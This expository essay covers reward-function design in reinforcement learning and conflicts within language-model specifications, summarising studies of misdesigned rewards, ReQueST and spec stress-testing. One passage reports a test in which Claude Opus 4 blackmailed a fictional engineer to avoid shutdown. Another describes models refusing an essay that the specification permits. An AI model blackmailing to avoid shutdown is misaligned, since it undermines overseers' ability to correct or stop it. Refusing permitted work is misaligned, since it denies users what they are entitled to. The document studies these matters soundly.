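In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. A reward function assigns a number R(s, a, s′) to each step, where s is the situation before the step, a is the agent's action and s′ is the situation afterwards. The return is the sum of these numbers over a whole run, and training searches for the behaviour with the highest expected return. Many programmers also give later rewards less weight. Here the reward function expresses the value premise, the simulator contains the factual assumptions, and the agent's behaviour is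 the outcome. An engineer writes a reward function, trains an agent with it, watches what the agent does, and revises the function if the behaviour looks wrong.

### Learning from trial and error

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, observed 30 people with training in reinforcement learning as they went round this loop. Their agent lived on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another, and its task was to spend as many of 200 steps as possible not hungry. It was hungry unless it had just eaten, it couldn't eat while thirsty, and on every step it had a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty. The simplest reward function gives one point for each step without hunger. Nearly all the participants added points or penalties for other things, although the available algorithms could learn without them. One participant chose these numbers:

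| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

The agent does best under this ranking by standing at the water and drinking forever, even though the ranking looks sensible. Suppose the food is nine steps away. On a lucky trip, the agent walks there without getting thirsty (2.7 points), eats about ten times before thirst stops it (8.65), walks back hungry and thirsty (−9) and drinks (0.3). The trip earns 2.65 points in 29 steps. Drinking for 29 steps earns 8.7.

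Most participants chose their numbers by asking how good each situation was, and only 30 per cent mentioned how the points would add up. Of the 30 participants, 16 submitted a function that rewarded the wrong behaviour for at least some positions of the food and water. Eleven of those 16 functions worked when the food and water were at adjacent corners, so an engineer who tested only that layout would have missed the error.

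Revising a reward function by its results also tends to fit it to one learning algorithm. One participant tried a function that scored 138,092 on the real task with a standard algorithm, then settled on another that scored 1,031 with the same algorithm. By Booth and colleagues' measure, 15 of 22 participants made a similar choice. That figure probably exaggerates the problem, because a bonus for the best combination of function and algorithm gave participants a reason to fit one to the other. But when the researchers ran 5,196 reward functions through the same algorithm with two different discount factors, the two rankings of the functions were almost unrelated. One function averaged between 5,000 and 20,000 points with the first discount factor and between 87,000 and 102,000 with the second.

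Bad behaviour is therefore weak evidence against a reward function if the engineer has tried only one way of learning from that function. Yet in a separate group of 24 experts, 92 per cent told Booth and colleagues that they had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error.

### A crash every 110 metres

One can check what a function rewards by calculation, without running a learning algorithm. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, did this for published functions that researchers had used to train simulated cars. They compared a successful drive, a drive that ends in a crash halfway, and a car that stays parked. The comparison was possible for nine functions, and seven of them scored the crash above staying parked, though one of the seven came from a racing game. One function gives a point for each metre of progress and deducts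 0.00002 points for wrecking the car and 2 for leaving the lane. A car that crashes after 500 metres gets about 501 points, and a parked car gets none.

The other two functions ranked the three drives correctly, so Knox and colleagues asked how many crashes each would tolerate. One of them, which Isele and colleagues published in 2018, trains a car to cross a junction within 20 seconds. It subtracts 0.01 for every fifth of a second, subtracts 10 for a collision and adds 1 for getting across. If a crossing takes four seconds, the returns are:

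- success: 1 − 20 × 0.01 = 0.8
- crash halfway: −10 − 10 × 0.01 = −10.1
- staying put until time runs out: −100 × 0.01 = −1

Let p be the probability of success at which driving and staying put score equally. Then

0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1

which gives p = 9.1/10.9, or about 0.835. That is roughly five successful crossings for every crash. A crossing is about 20 metres long and a crash ends it halfway, so the car covers (5.06 + 0.5) × 20, or about 110 metres, per crash. Under this function, any car that crashes less often than that is better than one that never moves.

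Knox and colleagues compared these rates with a rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. Even the most cautious of the nine functions would accept about 2,000 times as many crashes per kilometre. By the same formula, the junction function would need a collision penalty of about 180,000 instead of 10 to demand the safety of a drunk teenager. (This comparison is a little unfair, since junctions are more dangerous than the average stretch of road.)

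Probably no one thought a crash every 110 metres was acceptable. A low penalty can be useful in training, because an agent that loses too many points for its early crashes may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it during training until it reaches the level people want. The engineer can then state the real objective separately from whatever helps the agent learn. Of the papers Knox and colleagues examined closely, eight included such learning aids, and none of the eight explained which rewards were aids and which expressed the objective.

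### Asking about behaviour that hasn't happened

Somebody had to think of the comparison with a parked car. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) had already tried to automate the search for such revealing cases in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*. Their system, ReQueST, learns a reward function from people's verdicts instead of having people write one.

1. An agent moves at random in a training environment, and the system learns from the recordings to predict what follows each action.
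2. Using these predictions, the system constructs hypothetical behaviour that no agent has carried out.
3. A user labels each step good, unsafe or neutral, and several neural networks learn to predict the labels.
4. The second and third steps repeat until the user is satisfied. An agent then plans its actions to get the highest predicted reward.

The system searches for four kinds of behaviour to show the user: behaviour the networks disagree about most, behaviour they score highest, behaviour they score lowest, and behaviour unlike anything the user has already labelled. High-scoring behaviour matters because an agent will seek it out, even when the score is wrong. Low-scoring behaviour provides examples of danger, which ordinary recordings may lack.

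Reddy and colleagues illustrate the idea with trolleys. If one track is always empty, someone who counts lives and someone who refuses to cause a death by diverting the trolley will give the same answers, however many cases they judge. Their answers will differ if the trolley is heading for several people and there are fewer people, but at least one, on the other track. A search for cases on which the candidate reward functions disagree would find this one.

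In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding a trap. It started far from the trap in training but close to it in the final test. At first, the learned reward function wrongly gave high rewards for continuing past the goal. The system constructed examples of this and the user labelled them neutral, which corrected the error before any agent acted on it. The final function recognised every unsafe position, and the agent never entered the trap. The comparison methods showed the user only what agents did in the training environment, where they rarely came near the trap. Their functions recognised no unsafe positions, and their agents failed 75 per cent of the time.

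Much of this advantage comes from the experiment's design, because Reddy and colleagues deliberately put the danger where the comparison methods wouldn't find it. ReQueST also did better in a car-racing game with no such difference between training and test, and in reading handwritten digits. But in all three experiments the "user" was a program that always applied the correct standard, whereas a person can misjudge or misunderstand a case. The racing game worked best when the system kept to realistic behaviour, partly because strange examples are hard for people to interpret, while the trap experiment needed unrealistic jumps across the map. Reddy and colleagues add that people may be unable to judge behaviour whose consequences take a long time to appear, such as managing a public transport system.

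After these three studies, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that researchers working on self-driving cars still paid too little attention to designing rewards and had trouble combining conflicting objectives.

### Conflicts between written principles

Companies that train language models now write many of the models' objectives in prose. A constitution or model specification describes how a model should behave, and developers use it to produce or grade the examples the model learns from. Principles in prose don't need numerical weights, so two of them can conflict without anyone having decided which matters more.

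Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, searched for such conflicts. They started with a list of 3,307 values that other researchers had found in conversations with Anthropic's Claude models, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had language models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user about to address the board wants a paragraph promising that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. They also added versions that leaned towards one value or the other, for a total of more than 410,000 scenarios.

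Twelve models from four companies answered the requests. Zhang and colleagues then scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value, and measured disagreement between the models by the standard deviation of their scores. The models diverged substantially in more than 70,000 scenarios.

Disagreement alone doesn't show that a document is flawed, particularly when the models come from different companies. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared five OpenAI models' answers with OpenAI's own specification, the only detailed one available to the public. (Several of the researchers worked at Anthropic, a competitor.) An answer failed if at least two of the three language models acting as judges found that it broke the specification or couldn't clearly determine that it complied. If five models answer very differently and every answer fails, there may be no answer that satisfies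 all the rules. All five failed in 9.7 per cent of the scenarios with the most disagreement and in 0.7 per cent of those with the least.

However, the judges often disagreed. Any two of them agreed on between 68 and 77 per cent of answers. Their kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42. If one judge's objection is enough for an answer to fail, the failure rate rises from 9.7 to 49.4 per cent. Some of the disagreement is informative because it exposes conflicts between rules that even their author might not know how to resolve. For example, one user wanted to turn a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust into slang and emojis for social media, and the model declined. One judge approved because the specification allows a model to push back against requests that harm the user's interests. Another objected because it also allows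 users to transform their own material.

In another scenario, all five models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues count this as a violation because, under the specification, models should present views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion. In one of the specification's examples, a model draws up a business plan for a tobacco company without moral comment. Someone who disapproves of the refusals will blame OpenAI's training, but someone who approves of them has to change the rule. An exception just for vaccines would not settle how models should handle other false health claims.

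Zhang and colleagues recommend clearer definitions, more examples and explicit treatment of difficult cases. They don't report that OpenAI revised any rule as a result, so their study covers searching for a bad outcome and part of tracing it back, but not correcting the rule.

### Letting cases change the principles

Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, proposes a method for that last step. In Anthropic's constitutional AI, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using written principles. Brophy thinks this resembles reflective equilibrium but works in only one direction, because bad answers never lead to changes in the principles. He recommends wide reflective equilibrium, in which the principles and the answers can each be revised in light of the other. A company can already change its written principles between models, so in practice his proposal would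 add a regular procedure for doing so.

Brophy considers the objection that people could reach several incompatible equilibria, and replies that people can compare equilibria by scope, simplicity and explanatory power, as scientists compare theories. This helps less when people disagree about how much simplicity matters. Freivogel's simulated agents sometimes reached incompatible views even with identical weights. A company with users in many countries would also have to decide whose judgements to start from.

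One of Brophy's examples shows that a bad outcome need not be evidence against a principle. In a 2025 test, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. Brophy infers that developers need a deeper moral method. But Anthropic was already training the model to be harmless, and the blackmail violated that aim. Rewriting the aim might not have helped, since the model had failed to follow it.

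A principle can also be right in general and wrong for a particular job. In *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI*, Asscher and Musolesi (2026) point out that lawyers owe their clients some partisanship and that doctors may have to ask intrusive questions. They propose giving a model a series of similar scenarios to find out how it balances such professional duties against general ethics, and then changing the balance if necessary. One could, for instance, ask for a translation of a hateful speech for a court, then for a historian, then for a party leaflet, and see when the translation becomes less faithful. Asscher and Musolesi accept that people will disagree about when it should become less faithful. Their paper is a proposal and doesn't yet provide evidence of how often such tests would lead anyone to rewrite a principle.

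### Three faults that look alike

Suppose a simulated delivery car learns to take a short cut along the pavement. The designers may wrongly value speed over the safety of pedestrians. They may have the right values but have written the objective badly, for example by making the penalty for endangering people too small. Or the simulator may wrongly leave pedestrians off the pavements, so that even a huge penalty never applies. The car does the same thing in all three cases, but the designers can tell them apart by asking two questions.

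| Fault | Do the designers accept the short cut when someone describes it in plain words? | Which route scores higher in an accurate simulator? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | Yes | Pavement |
| Right value, badly written | No | Pavement |
| Flaw in the simulator | No | Road |

The first question must mention the people on the pavement, since designers who have forgotten about them might accept the short cut too. For the second question, Knox and colleagues recommend scoring the bad behaviour and a version changed just enough to remove what is bad about it. If driving on the road already scores higher than the short cut in the original simulator, the car has failed to learn, and none of the three faults is the cause.

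Mistaking one fault for another leads to a worse repair. If an engineer responds to the missing pedestrians by subtracting points for touching the kerb, the car will stop taking the short cut in this simulator. But it will also lose points for mounting an empty kerb to let an ambulance pass, and the simulator will still contain no pedestrians. One fault can also hide another. If a simulator wrongly makes pavements impassable, a car with a badly written reward will stay off them in simulation, and the fault in the reward will appear only on a real street.

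For language models, the second question is harder because a document written in prose doesn't give outcomes a score. The best substitute is to ask several readers which answer the document requires. If they agree on an answer that the document's writers reject, the writers have expressed themselves badly or want something other than what they thought. If the readers disagree, as the three judges often did, the document is unclear or contradicts itself. The invented users can also be unrealistic, and a rule that fails only for requests nobody makes may not need revising.

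### Whether the tests reach the values

Most of this work tests how well people have expressed a value, not whether the value itself is right. Booth and colleagues told participants what the task was. In Reddy and colleagues' experiments, a program's labels defined what was good, so if a user had wrongly labeled the trap good, the agent would have headed for it. Zhang and colleagues' judges compared answers only with the specification. A specification that consistently required models to deceive members of one religion would pass a test for conflicts.

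Sometimes comparing outcomes also corrects a belief about what is worth having. Knox and colleagues considered rewarding a car for the proportion of the route it completes. A taxi that always stops halfway would then score the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the others before they start. They would much rather use the second, so they concluded that progress towards a destination isn't valuable in proportion to distance. Someone who had never thought about it might have believed that it was, and the comparison would correct that belief as well as the formula. Although Knox and colleagues criticise trial and error, they accept changes to the objective if watching the agent has changed the designer's understanding of what the task should achieve.

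Conflicts between principles can also reveal that a principle is too strong. A person may believe that a model should always assume good intentions and that it should never give dangerous help. When a researcher asks for information that could also be used as a weapon, no answer satisfies both principles, and the person discovers that at least one is too strong. Counting such conflicts does not show which principle to weaken, so a person has to judge the case.

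Values are easiest to test when designers state the trade-offs openly. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every effect of a drive in money, including the risk of death. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, so avoiding a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone would be worth $11.60. A car using this figure would not take a detour costing its passenger $12 in time and fuel to spare a pedestrian that risk. Designers could simulate a city full of such cars and show the results to pedestrians as well as passengers. If people understood the risks and still found them unacceptable, they would be objecting to the price placed on a life, and correcting the code or the simulator would not answer that objection.
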